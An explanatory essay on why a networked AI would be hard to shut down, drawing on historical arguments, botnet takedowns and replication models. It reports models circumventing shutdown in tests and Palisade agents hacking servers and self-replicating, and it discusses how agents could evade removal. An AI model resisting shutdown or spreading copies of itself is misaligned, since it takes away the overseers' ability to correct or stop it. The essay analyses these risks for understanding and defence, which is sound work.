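# Why a Networked AI Is Hard to Shut Down, and What Destroying the Internet Would Cost

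## What is the argument, and where does it come from?

A networked AI is an artificial-intelligence system, or a group of cooperating systems, that runs on many connected machines. Since at least the 1990s, some writers have argued that people could not stop such a system even if it became dangerous, because switching off one machine would leave the others running, and switching off all of them would wreck the economy that relies on them. These writers are responding to the natural idea that somebody could always switch off a rogue AI, meaning one that acts outside the control of the people responsible for it.

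Written out in full, the reply has four steps:

1. A networked AI runs on many machines, so no single one of them is its off switch.
2. Stopping it for certain therefore means disabling the network, or computing at large.
3. Society depends on the network and on computing, so the result would be mass unemployment and hardship.
4. People will therefore refuse to do it, or will do it too late.

### What there is to switch off

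A model is the program at the core of a modern AI system. Its developers run a training process that adjusts a huge quantity of numbers until the program performs well, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. The learned numbers are called the model's weights and are stored in a file. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. A copy is one running instance that can work without the others. Stopping a copy is a little like closing a document, because the file stays on the disk and a person or another program can open it again.

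An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions by itself, such as running programs or using accounts, to complete a task. Large models mostly run in data centres, which are buildings full of computers with their own cooling and power equipment.

People often use "the internet" loosely to mean three separate things: the network itself, the computers attached to it, and the electricity grid that powers both. The network, which is the internet proper, consists of the cables, radio links and routing equipment that carry data between computers under shared rules. The computers, from phones to data-centre servers, can keep working when the connection fails. Cutting the internet would therefore separate the copies of a networked AI from one another and from most of the people using them, but it might not stop any of the copies. Cutting the grid would stop most of them once the batteries and backup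 generators ran out, but the weights would still be on the disks when the power returned.

"Shutting down" a networked AI can mean very different things. A targeted shutdown stops particular models, accounts or data centres while the rest of the internet keeps running. A global shutdown disables the whole internet, or all computing, at once.

### How each step can fail

In Step 1, "no single off switch" does not follow from "many machines". A company may run one model in twenty data centres and be able to stop it everywhere with one command, because the same control software manages all twenty. The step holds only where the copies have no common operator who can still command them. It is also weak for a model so large that only a few sites have the hardware to run it.

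Step 2 depends on the words "for certain". There are many possible measures between shutting down one machine and shutting down every machine. Officials could close the accounts that an AI agent uses, disconnect the data centres where it is running, and hunt for the remaining copies one at a time. A few might survive on obscure computers, and how much that matters depends on what they could do there. The step can also fail because computers work without the internet, so even a total disconnection might not stop every copy. Humanity would then have suffered all the harm of losing the internet without being certain that the AI had been stopped.

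Step 3 needs to specify how long the internet is down, because the harm depends on the length of the shutdown and on which essential services can carry on without a connection. Losing the internet for an hour would annoy most people, while losing it for a year would be much more serious. Disruption also does not automatically cause unemployment, since a shop that cannot take card payments for a day does not usually dismiss its staff.

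Step 4 is a prediction about human behaviour, and people may still act when acting would cause severe damage. Governments closed large parts of their economies in 2020 to slow a virus. The step also combines two predictions, that people will refuse to act and that they will act too late. People who refuse have seen the danger and decided against acting, while those who act too late may have failed to notice it or spent the available weeks arguing over whose machines to turn off. Either could happen even if step 3 is an exaggeration, because decision-makers act on the damage they expect, which may be larger or smaller than the actual damage.

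### From Butler's letter to Joy's essay

The worry about dependence is much older than the computer. On 13 June 1863, the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler, who was then farming sheep in New Zealand and used the pen name Cellarius. Butler applied the theory of evolution, which Darwin had published four years earlier, to clocks and steam engines, and concluded in a mostly serious tone that people were breeding their own successors. He thought people and machines depended on each other. Machines needed people to feed them, mend them and build new ones, while people owed machines "innumerable benefits". To illustrate this dependence, he imagined Britain suddenly losing all its animals and foreign trade, with a terrible loss of human life.

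Butler then called for the destruction of every machine. If this was impossible in the present state of human affairs, he argued, that would prove that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest". This is an early form of step 4, and the reasoning is weak because it treats unwillingness to give something up as inability. A town that keeps its looms because it likes having clothes is not enslaved to them. The same mistake appears in later versions of the argument.

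Butler made the argument better nine years later, in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). In a 1901 preface, which a newspaper correspondent cites in *Butler and Mesopotamia*, he described the letter as the first part of the novel. The narrator visits a country that destroyed its machines centuries ago, after a learned man wrote a book against them. The learned man imagines every machine vanishing at once, down to knives and clothing, along with all knowledge of how to make more. He reckons that humanity would be extinct in six weeks, apart from a few wretches who would soon be worse off than monkeys. He concludes that total destruction is out of the question, but that people should destroy as many machines as they can do without, and do it early.

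The Erewhonians follow this advice and abolish everything invented in the preceding 271 years, a figure they reach after long wrangling over whether to spare a mangle popular with washerwomen. The joke is relevant to step 2. Butler saw that a society could keep some machines and give up others, and that drawing the line would be a political fight. In the novel, the abolition provokes a reaction that nearly succeeds, and many years of civil war are said to have halved the population.

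The idea of an off switch appears in a BBC radio talk given on 15 May 1951 by Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science. He said that even if people could keep thinking machines in their place, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", we would feel greatly humbled as a species. He assumed for the sake of argument that the switch would work, and had little reason to examine it, since the few computers of 1951 were room-sized and not networked. In another talk from about the same time, he said he expected machines to take control at some stage, and named *Erewhon* as the model. He also said that the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, but he did not connect this with the difficulty of turning them off.

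Kevin Warwick, then professor of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things) at the University of Reading, made that connection in *Come in humans, your time is up*, a newspaper article of 7 March 1997. He observed that machine intelligence need not sit in one place, because networks can spread decision-making over a wide area. Such a network might only run banking, the stock exchange and trade. A network with weapons would be more dangerous, and Warwick imagined two hostile automatic defence systems, each with a reason to fire first. To the objection that people can always switch a machine off, he replied that a country that switched off its defence system would leave itself exposed to its enemy. His answer on switching off the internet was "Impossible, it is too big, we are too dependent on it."

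That sentence contains most of the four-step argument, but it combines two separate claims: that the internet is too big for people to switch off, and that they depend on it too much to be willing to. If it is too big to switch off, our dependence doesn't affect the outcome. If only our dependence stops us, we are able to switch it off, and we would have to decide whether the danger is worse than the loss. Warwick offered no figures for either claim. His military example is more careful because he specifies who would suffer and why. The side that disarms first loses, whatever its machines are doing for the economy.

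Warwick's book *March of the Machines* had come out the day before the article. Andrew (1999) noted in a review that it later reappeared, slightly revised, as *In the Mind of the Machine*. In the book Warwick added another reason for pessimism, that machines able to modify themselves might gradually develop a will to survive and so resist being turned off. Many colleagues disliked all this. Colton (2000), in *Cyborg off his Christmas tree*, complained on behalf of the committee of Britain's largest AI society that Warwick was distorting the field's image.

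The fullest early statement of the dependence half of the argument came from Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people. Joy (2000) reproduced the passage in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired* magazine. Joy, who was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had read it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and was troubled by it before he learned who wrote it. He called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning.

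Kaczynski described a gradual drift into dependence on machines, in which people don't knowingly hand over power and machines don't seize it. People let machines make more decisions because the machines' decisions turn out better. Society grows more complicated as a result, until people can no longer make the decisions that keep it running. They then cannot just turn the machines off, because doing so "would amount to suicide". This argument doesn't require a network, and it would hold even if every machine had a working off switch. It also goes further than step 3, because a society can recover from even severe unemployment, whereas the people Kaczynski describes have lost the knowledge they would need to manage without the machines.

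Joy thought computer networks were the lesser worry. He had worked on networking for 25 years and knew that programs could replicate out of control on a network, but he judged that at worst this would disable a machine or take down a network. He was more alarmed by robots, engineered organisms and molecular machines that could copy themselves in the physical world. In his essay he discussed dependence and replication across networks separately, whereas Warwick had combined them. The security technologist Bruce Schneier later came closer to combining them. In *Rise of the Machines*, he describes a "world-sized web" of phones, sensors, cloud computers and AI acting directly on physical things, and says that turning our computers off, the last resort of the past, will no longer work.

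### Resistance and reach

A shutdown can fail because the machine resists it or because people cannot reach all of the machine. Either can happen without the other. A model that strongly tends to avoid shutdown is fairly easy to stop if it runs on one computer in a locked room with no network cable, while a model that doesn't resist at all may be impossible to remove if thousands of strangers have copies of its weights and some of them ignore the request to delete them. Resistance can make the problem of reach worse, for instance if an AI agent sets up more copies to avoid being stopped. But the problem of reach exists even without resistance, and it is the one that matters for the four steps.

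Researchers disagree about whether AI systems would resist shutdown. The usual argument that they would is that staying switched on helps an agent achieve almost any goal. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) replies that an agent may have several goals at once, including respect for human wishes, and that a catastrophe would set back many goals. He also finds the experimental evidence thin. In the most thorough test he discusses, researchers gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and announced partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, circumvented the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to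 comply. The test involved no serious harm, and o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 all date from 2025. Even if Thorstad is right on every point, the problem of reach remains.

The same separation guided Oliver Sourbut, a writer on AI risk, when officials at the British Foreign Office asked him whether a dangerous AI could simply be unplugged. He left motives aside and listed six properties that make any system hard to unplug:

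- Rapidity: the system gains power so fast that nobody reacts in time, even with a hand near the switch.
- Imperceptibility: people fail to notice the growth in power, or they notice it and miss the harmful direction.
- Robustness: the system has redundancy, meaning more parts or paths than it needs, so that the loss of some does not stop the whole.
- Dependence: removing the system would damage other things that people value.
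- Defence: the system has protection, which might be weapons or hacking skill but could equally be propaganda or a legal right.
- Expansionism: the system replicates or grows, so that there is more of it to find every day.

The properties come in degrees, and Sourbut thinks that enough of any one could make a system very hard to unplug. Rapidity and imperceptibility account for the "too late" in step 4, which Warwick and Kaczynski hardly discussed. Dependence accounts for step 3 and the refusal in step 4. Defence is the property closest to resistance, although a company's lawyers could defend a system that has no preferences.

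Step 1 needs robustness and expansionism. Sourbut especially emphasizes expansionism because it tends to produce the other properties. A system that keeps replicating also acquires spare parts and a means of repair. Robustness can arise without a rogue AI or an accident, because software engineers build it on purpose. They regard a single point of failure as a serious defect and work hard to keep a service running when one of its machines loses power.

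## Why does disabling one machine not stop a networked AI?

Disabling one machine stops a networked AI only if the other machines cannot work without it. That depends on what each machine holds, which might be part of a model, a whole copy, one agent in a team, or a few text files describing an agent whose model runs elsewhere. Engineers use all four arrangements, and each fails in a different way when a machine is lost.

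### Four ways to spread an AI over many machines

A large model often does not fit on one chip, so engineers split its weights among several. Typically each chip holds a few of the model's layers, which are successive stages of calculation, and passes its results to the next chip. The model needs every chip to produce each word, so if one fails, the whole model stops until somebody loads the missing weights onto a replacement. Splitting a model among more chips therefore makes it more fragile. If eight chips each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, all eight work at once only about 99.2% of the time. A model split this way across every computer in the world, as some people imagine a rogue AI would be, would run very slowly because its results would cross long-distance connections many times for each word. Losing a few ordinary computers would also stop it, unless it kept spares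 of every part.

A popular chat service runs many complete copies of a model. Users connect to a single address, where a program called a load balancer passes each request to a copy with room for it. When one copy stops, the load balancer sends its requests to the others, and users may notice only slower replies. The service keeps running after losing any one machine, though its operator can still stop every copy.

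A company may also divide one job among several agents, with one planning the work while others write programs, check results or place orders. If a worker is stopped, the planner can usually give its task to another agent. Losing the planner is more serious, unless another agent can take over from its notes. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to. Stopping one agent ends the wider activity only if the others depend on it or if people can interrupt them too, and stopping all of them doesn't undo what other people or programs have already done with their output. Sienicki and Sienicki don't think this makes distributed systems uncontrollable, because operators can build barriers between the parts and agree beforehand on who may order a coordinated stop. The agents in a team also tend to share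 a task list, a file store and an account with a model provider, any of which is a better target than an individual agent.

The newest arrangement keeps very little on each machine. OpenClaw, an open-source program that became popular in early 2026, turns a general-purpose language model into an agent that can work for long periods. What makes one OpenClaw agent different from another is a small set of text files that record its personality, operating rules and memories. The model usually runs on the computers of a company that charges per request. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) put thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and used this separation to vary the personality file, operating rules and underlying model independently.

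The essay *Personality Self-Replicators* explains why the separation matters for shutdown. The files total about 50 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph, and an agent can send them to another rented computer in under a second. The rest of the software is free to download. The new agent has the same personality and memories as the old one, and it can call the same model, or another company's model if the first company refuses to serve it. This is a light form of self-replication. Self-replication means that an AI system sets up a working copy of itself or of another model on another machine, and researchers have begun to measure how well AI systems can do it unaided.

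People could still intervene in at least four places, according to the essay. Hosting companies can shut down the rented computers, model companies can refuse the agent's requests, payment companies can block its money, and security experts can exploit flaws in the agent software. None of these is sure to work. A hosting company has to notice the agent first, and from outside it looks like any other web application that calls a language model. An agent that pays in cryptocurrency is harder to cut off than one with a credit card. In early 2026, only the most sophisticated models could sustain a long-running agent, which gave a few companies strong control over such agents. A capable open-weight model removes that control, because anyone can download its weights and its maker cannot recall them. The essay therefore rates the difficulty of shutdown anywhere from simple to very difficult.

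### How a cloud service replaces what somebody stops

A company with tens of thousands of machines has to expect some of them to fail every day, so its engineers don't start each copy of a program by hand. They use a control program, or orchestrator, and tell it how many copies they want. Kubernetes, which began at Google, is the best-known example. An orchestrator repeats a short routine:

1. It checks which copies are still responding.
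2. It compares their number with the number that the operator has set.
3. If there are too few, it picks a machine with spare capacity, loads the software there and starts a new copy.
4. Once the new copy responds, the load balancer begins sending it requests.

The orchestrator, the program that keeps a set number of copies running, responds the same way whether a machine has broken down or an official has unplugged it. If a service has 200 copies and somebody disables the machine running one of them, the orchestrator detects that only 199 remain and starts another, which may take only minutes even for a large model. But if somebody with the operator's password sets the desired number to zero, the orchestrator stops all 200 and leaves them off.

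The redundancy therefore protects the service against accidents and outsiders, but doesn't prevent its own operator from shutting it down. The operator can have trouble doing so if somebody else gains control of the orchestrator, or if copies are running where the orchestrator can't reach them. Even a well-run company may have a separate orchestrator in each data centre, and has to remember to change the target number in all of them.

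### The odds that one copy survives

Now suppose that an AI has n copies with no common operator, and that the authorities try to remove all of them. Each copy has the same probability q of being found and removed. If the removals are independent, meaning that removing one copy makes no difference to the chance of removing another, the probability of removing all of them is q multiplied by itself n times, or qⁿ. The probability that at least one copy survives is:

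1 − qⁿ

The result rises quickly with the number of copies:

| Copies | Each removed with probability 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 99.997% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 500 | almost 100% | 99.3% | 39% |

A campaign with a 99% chance of removing each copy will probably miss at least one copy out of 100, and will miss five out of 500 on average. To bring the chance of any survivor among 100 copies below 1%, the authorities would need about a 99.99% chance of removing each one. This is the best mathematical case for saying "for certain" in step 2.

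The calculation assumes that copies fail independently, but copies that pay from the same account, run on the same supplier's machines or contain the same software flaw can all fail together. Suppose that every copy depends on one cloud account, and that there is a 90% chance that the cloud company notices and closes it. The chance that any copy survives is then at most 10%, whether there are 100 copies or 100,000. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly observe that safeguards may look separate but fail together if they rely on the same communications or institutions. They conclude that the number of safeguards matters less than what supports them, and the same is true of an AI's copies.

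Differences between the copies have the opposite effect. Suppose the authorities are certain to remove 99 copies but cannot reach the hundredth, which is on a private server in a country that refuses to help. Their average success rate is still 99%, but the chance that at least one copy survives is now 100% instead of 63%. The authorities would therefore learn more by finding out what the copies have in common, and which ones have nothing in common with the rest, than by counting them.

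### Copying against removal

The formula treats the campaign as a single sweep of a fixed number of copies. If the AI can replicate, the survivors can rebuild. Let N be the number of copies, r the average number of new copies that each copy makes per day, and d the fraction of copies that people remove per day. The number then changes at the rate:

dN/dt = (r − d)N

The left-hand side is the change in N per day. The number of copies grows exponentially if r is larger than d and shrinks exponentially if r is smaller. A copy lasts 1/d days on average.

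A four-day difference in the average life of a copy can decide whether the AI dies out or spreads. Suppose each copy makes one new copy every 10 days, so r is 0.1. If copies last 8 days on average, d is 0.125 and the number of copies shrinks by about 2.5% a day, falling from 1,000 to one in about 276 days. If copies last 12 days, d is about 0.083 and the number grows by about 1.7% a day, doubling roughly every 42 days.

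A networked AI spreads only if its copies last long enough to make more than one new copy each, on average. If a copy makes a new one every 10 days, it makes 0.8 on average with a life of 8 days and 1.2 with a life of 12 days. Epidemiologists use the same threshold for infectious diseases, where an outbreak shrinks if each patient infects fewer than one other person on average. The authorities can get below the threshold without finding every copy at once. They can find copies sooner, or they can slow copying by fixing software flaws and checking who is renting servers. If copies last 12 days, slowing the AI from one new copy every 10 days to one every 13 would be enough to make it shrink.

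A single sweep that leaves these rates unchanged reduces the number of copies only temporarily. Removing 99% of 1,000 copies leaves about ten. If they then double every 42 days, there will be 1,000 again in about nine months. With so few left, the copies might also die out by chance. In the simplest random version of the model, the probability of this is d/r raised to the power of the number of surviving copies, or about 16% for ten copies.

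The model also assumes that r and d stay constant, which can't be true for long. Each new copy needs somewhere to run, so growth slows as the available machines fill up. The maximum number of copies depends on the hardware each one needs.

### What one copy needs

A model's size in memory is the number of its parameters, the learned numbers in its weights, multiplied by the space each one takes. *Personality Self-Replicators* assumes two bytes per parameter, so a model with 500 billion parameters fills a terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. Engineers can often round each parameter to fit in one byte with little loss of quality, and a terabyte then holds a trillion parameters.

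An ordinary disk can store that much cheaply, but to run the model at a useful speed, the weights need to be in fast memory attached to the chips. A server with eight AI chips of about 140 gigabytes each has roughly 1.1 terabytes of this memory, enough for one copy of a trillion-parameter model and a little of the temporary data it produces while running. By the same arithmetic, a model with 27 billion parameters needs 27 gigabytes and fits on one high-end 32-gigabyte graphics card, the kind some people buy to play games. Rounding the weights further makes both models smaller but somewhat reduces their quality.

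In the earlier examples, 100 copies of the trillion-parameter model would therefore use 800 chips, and 500 copies would use 4,000. Each copy of the 27-billion-parameter model would need one graphics card. An agent that exists only as text needs almost nothing on its own machine, because somebody else's data centre runs the model.

Size also affects how quickly a copy can move. On a slow home connection that uploads 10 megabits per second, 50 kilobytes take a fraction of a second, whereas a terabyte takes more than nine days. A data centre's connection could be a thousand times faster and send the terabyte in about 13 minutes, but security staff can more easily notice a transfer that large. A copy doesn't have to transfer its own weights if it can download the same open-weight model from a public site.

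### What happened to Conficker, GameOver Zeus and Emotet

Criminals have run programs on other people's computers against the wishes of the authorities for decades, so some of this reasoning can be tested. A worm is a program that spreads by itself from one computer to another. A botnet is a large group of infected computers that one hidden operator controls. These programs were far less capable than a modern AI agent, so their persistence came from the number of machines, the negligence of the owners and the skill of the operators.

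Conficker, a worm that built a botnet, appeared in November 2008 and exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed about four weeks earlier, but many people had not installed the fix. *Conficker and beyond*, an empirical study, cites reports of about 7 million to 15 million infected computers. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, describes the struggle to contain the worm. Every day, each infected computer generated a list of 250 internet addresses and tried to contact them for orders. The worm's author needed to register only one of these addresses to send orders, so the defenders had to block all 250. A coalition of companies, researchers and internet administrators did this. The author then released a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day, and the coalition had less than three weeks to organise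 the blocking with more than 100 countries.

Despite a few errors, the coalition mostly succeeded, and it stopped the author from taking control of the botnet as a whole. Conficker did little harm without its author's orders, but millions of computers still carried the worm. The coalition's members thought their biggest failure was in cleaning those computers.

*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) estimates how infections with the Conficker worm declined in 62 countries. It uses almost six years of records from the defenders' servers, which logged each attempt by an infected computer to contact one of the blocked addresses. Nearly a million machines were still infected, although the attackers had abandoned the botnet years earlier. Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but these made no visible difference. People even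 seemed to clean infected machines more slowly than they replaced old Windows XP machines.

The growth model fits the curves well once it includes a ceiling. Infections rose quickly at first, then levelled off as the worm ran out of vulnerable computers, a pattern called logistic growth. After that, they fell by a roughly constant percentage each year, as the model predicts when removal is faster than copying. In the median country, infections fell 37% a year, halving about every 18 months. At that rate, a million infections would take about 30 years to fall to one.

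GameOver Zeus, a botnet that stole banking passwords, had no central server for the police to seize. It was peer-to-peer, so infected computers passed instructions and updates to one another. It first appeared around September 2011, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware* estimates that it infected 500,000 to 1 million computers and caused more than $100 million in losses. In 2014, under American court orders, police from more than ten countries worked with security companies to make the infected computers request instructions from substitute servers.

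By July, according to *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption*, all or nearly all of the active infected computers were out of the criminals' control, but the number of infections had fallen by only 31%. A year later, Asghari and colleagues called the operation a tug of war between attackers and defenders rather than a definitive takedown. They found that 15% of the internet addresses with GameOver Zeus also had Conficker, although this figure is rough because several computers can share an address and one computer can change addresses. A computer left open to one infection is often left open to the next, so removing a program doesn't necessarily reduce the number of computers where another could run.

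Peer-to-peer botnets can even keep spreading without their operators. Mozi infected home routers, video recorders and similar devices. In 2023, an unknown party used the botnet's own update system to send out a program to disable it. Nearly two years later, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, in *MoZombie*, still counted about 12,500 infected devices a day, although news reports had widely described the takedown as complete. That count was close to what other researchers had found in 2019 and 2022. Half of the infections lasted less than about ten and a half hours, but new ones replaced them at nearly the same rate. Nobody appeared to be controlling the botnet, and its program was still trying to exploit the same old security flaws.

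However, a network with no formal centre can still depend heavily on a few machines. Each device in Mozi keeps a list of other devices to contact. Mohammed and colleagues identified 83 devices that stayed active throughout their measurements and that 71% of all devices had listed at some point. Removing these 83 could do far more damage to the botnet than removing 83 at random.

Emotet shows how a botnet can return after an apparently complete removal. It began in 2014 as a program for stealing banking details, and its operators later rented access to infected computers to other criminals. *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, from the US Department of Justice, reports about 1.6 million apparently infected computers between April 2020 and January 2021. The operators controlled them through several hundred servers around the world, according to Eurojust's *World’s most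 dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). In January 2021 police took over this system and replaced the malicious program on some of the servers with their own file. Infected computers downloaded the file during their next routine update, and it cut them off from the criminals.

On 25 April the police used their control to uninstall Emotet from infected computers everywhere, but it returned in November. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) reports that the operators of TrickBot, another botnet, were installing new copies of Emotet on computers they already controlled. Security researchers quoted by The Hacker News said the revived botnet later reached about 130,000 computers in 179 countries, far fewer computers than before. The police had removed the copies, but the people who ran Emotet still had the program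 and could get infected computers from TrickBot's operators. For an AI, the equivalent would be deleting every running copy while somebody keeps the weights on a disk.

A change by Microsoft then did more lasting damage to Emotet than the police operation. Emotet spread mainly through Word and Excel email attachments containing macros, which are small programs inside a document. In July 2022 Microsoft began blocking macros by default in documents from the internet. *What's up with Emotet* (2023), published by the security company ESET, reports a sharp drop in infections and almost no activity that summer. The operators tried other kinds of file without much success, and the botnet went quiet in early April 2023. ESET thought the operators had most likely failed to find another method that worked as well, though it could not rule out that they were taking a break or had sold the botnet. In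 the growth model, the police raised d for a few months, while Microsoft lowered r and kept it low.

### Where an AI differs from small malware

The need for costly chips makes a large AI easier to remove than any of these programs. Conficker could run on any unprotected Windows computer, and it used so little capacity that the owner might never notice. A trillion-parameter model needs an eight-chip server. These servers are expensive, draw a lot of power and mostly belong to companies that keep track of who is using them. A million copies, about as many as Conficker still had after six years, would need eight million chips. A large AI therefore has much less room to spread than the worm had, and the authorities know where many of the suitable machines are, which they did not know for Conficker.

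In other ways an AI could be harder to deal with. An infected computer in a botnet mostly waits for orders, so defenders could make Conficker and GameOver Zeus nearly harmless while leaving the program on hundreds of thousands of machines. An AI agent with its own copy of the weights can decide what to do next without contacting anyone, so cutting its connections wouldn't make it harmless. Defenders would have to remove the copies themselves, and GameOver Zeus infections had fallen by only 31% when its operators had lost nearly all control of the botnet.

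An AI might also change its methods faster than a botnet does. Mozi has not changed since it lost its operators, and Emotet's operators spent months looking for a substitute for macros. An agent that could find new methods on its own would make both r and d hard to predict. *Personality Self-Replicators* adds that agents can edit the text files that define them, so successive copies differ. The copies that spread best and avoid removal become more common, even if none of them plans this. A slow campaign that removes the conspicuous agents first could leave a population that is harder to find.

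Agents that exist as text files are the most similar to small malware, since they are tiny, move easily and can run on almost any machine. The essay compares them to computer viruses and predicts that they will cause less harm than a model that can copy its own weights. They also depend on a model that runs elsewhere, so a company can disable thousands of them by refusing their requests, unless they have another model to use. They could switch to a 27-billion-parameter open-weight model, which fits on a single graphics card. There are far more such cards than eight-chip servers, and many are in private homes where no company monitors them. However, an agent using a model of this size would usually be less capable than one using the largest models.

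## Can today's AI systems spread to other machines?

In tests, AI agents have broken into computers, installed a working model there and used the new copy to attack the next machine. In 2026, agents built on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models also broke into real companies' systems, but neither developer has described a model that kept running there afterwards. Surviving on a machine takes different abilities from spreading to it, and researchers have measured those abilities much less well.

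### What an agent would need

In July 2023 METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, proposed studying whether agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to difficulties outside the laboratory. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) points out that an agent did not have to steal its own weights to qualify. It could write a new agent that called a company's model over the internet, much as today's text-file agents do. In November 2024 METR published a "rogue replication" threat model for agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown.

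*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview that draws on METR's work, lists the abilities such an agent needs: earning money for its running costs, obtaining computers, installing and maintaining copies on them, and adapting when circumstances or security measures change. Even if an agent can copy itself, it will not last long unless it can pay for a server or hide on someone else's.

Dozens or hundreds of small groups of agents that share no money or accounts would be especially hard to eliminate. Insurgents and criminal hackers organised this way have often survived well-funded campaigns against them. But an insurgent can hide in an ordinary house, while many thousands of copies of a large model would need so much hardware that suppliers and owners would be likely to notice.

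*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns of AI copies that keep running after their task ends, while the organisation that launched them thinks it has shut them down. No party would then have the authority to stop them everywhere. The paper does not show how likely this is, which would take experiments to find out.

### Palisade's experiment

Earlier tests of self-replication usually gave the agent access to the second computer. With that access, one open-weight model from 2024 succeeded 70% of the time. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) made the agent break into the second computer before copying itself. They did the work for Palisade Research, an American group that studies dangerous AI abilities, and published it on 7 May 2026.

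Each agent received one written instruction and had to find a security flaw in a target computer, obtain login details, take control, transfer the files a model needs and start the model. A trial counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests. The researchers ran more than 1,000 trials, and nobody helped the agents during them.

The researchers made the targets easy on purpose. Each ran a web application with one simple flaw and had none of the firewalls, rate limits or intrusion alarms that a company would normally have. Each application kept login details where real ones rarely do. The machines had suitable chips and enough disk space, and the researchers told the agents which machine to attack.

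Only the Qwen models, which the Chinese company Alibaba publishes with open weights, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT agents installed a Qwen model instead, because their own weights are not publicly available for transfer (Min, 2026, *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*). That model, Qwen3.5-122B, has 122 billion parameters and fills about 119 gigabytes.

| Agent's model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success, leaving out refusals | Success in all runs |
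|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

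The published rates exclude runs in which the model refused, which is reasonable for measuring ability but more than doubles GPT-5.4's figure. The refusals were inconsistent and depended on how the researchers worded the request. Because the samples are small, GPT-5.4's true rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 50%, and Opus 4.6's from about 65% to 90%.

Claude's improvement over the year came mostly from ordinary system administration, such as moving a very large file and getting the software to start, rather than from hacking. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but produced a working copy in only two. Opus 4.6 took full control in 35 of 36 runs and produced a working copy in 29. The targets were so easy to break into that there was no room to improve at hacking.

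The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian one. It broke into the American machine, copied itself there and launched the copy. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the copy in Finland did the same to the Indian one. Each of the three targets had a different security flaw. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes in total, and the last copy was still working when the researchers stopped the experiment.

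This was one successful chain, so it doesn't show how often such chains succeed. In separate tests on simulated machines, the larger Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of its attempts at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. If every copy had only one try, about one chain in a thousand would complete all three steps. A real agent could keep trying, but somebody might notice the failures.

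### How far the result carries outside the laboratory

Palisade also built a public simulator that models how the copies would multiply at the measured speeds and success rates. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that Opus produced 13,000 copies within twelve simulated hours. At that rate, the number of copies doubles about every 53 minutes. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets, all as weak as those in the experiment, and Palisade presents the result as an upper limit.

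The hardware alone makes the figure unrealistic. Qwen3.5-122B ran on two high-end chips, so 13,000 copies would need 26,000 chips, all in servers that an agent could reach and easily break into. Another problem is that the copies Opus installed were Qwen models, which were much worse than Opus at making the next copy.

Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* includes objections from two outside experts. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, said the experiment was a series of fairly standard break-in tasks. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, of HIM Business School, called the agent "more a worm with a planner attached". Sceptics also doubted that anyone could move hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network without creating suspicious traffic. Watkins thought a model as large as Anthropic's Claude Mythos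 could not feasibly replicate, and he worried more about criminals who use agents to speed up familiar attacks.

The objection about traffic is strong for an ordinary office but weaker for the places where a model could actually run. A connection of one gigabit per second can transfer 119 gigabytes in about 16 minutes, and companies that work with AI routinely move files of that size. Air and colleagues add that their agents transferred and set up the model differently from run to run, which makes it harder to write a rule that would detect every attempt.

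Watkins is probably right that criminals are the more immediate danger. But this does little to weaken the argument about shutdown, because a self-copying agent on thousands of machines would be just as hard to find whether a criminal launched it or it started spreading on its own.

The most serious limitation, which Air and colleagues raise themselves, is that they did not test whether an agent could find servers to spread to outside the laboratory. Such servers must have suitable chips, be reachable from the internet and contain a flaw the agent can exploit. Air and colleagues think finding them is probably the main bottleneck. Few servers on the public internet have suitable chips, although the number is growing and capable models are getting smaller.

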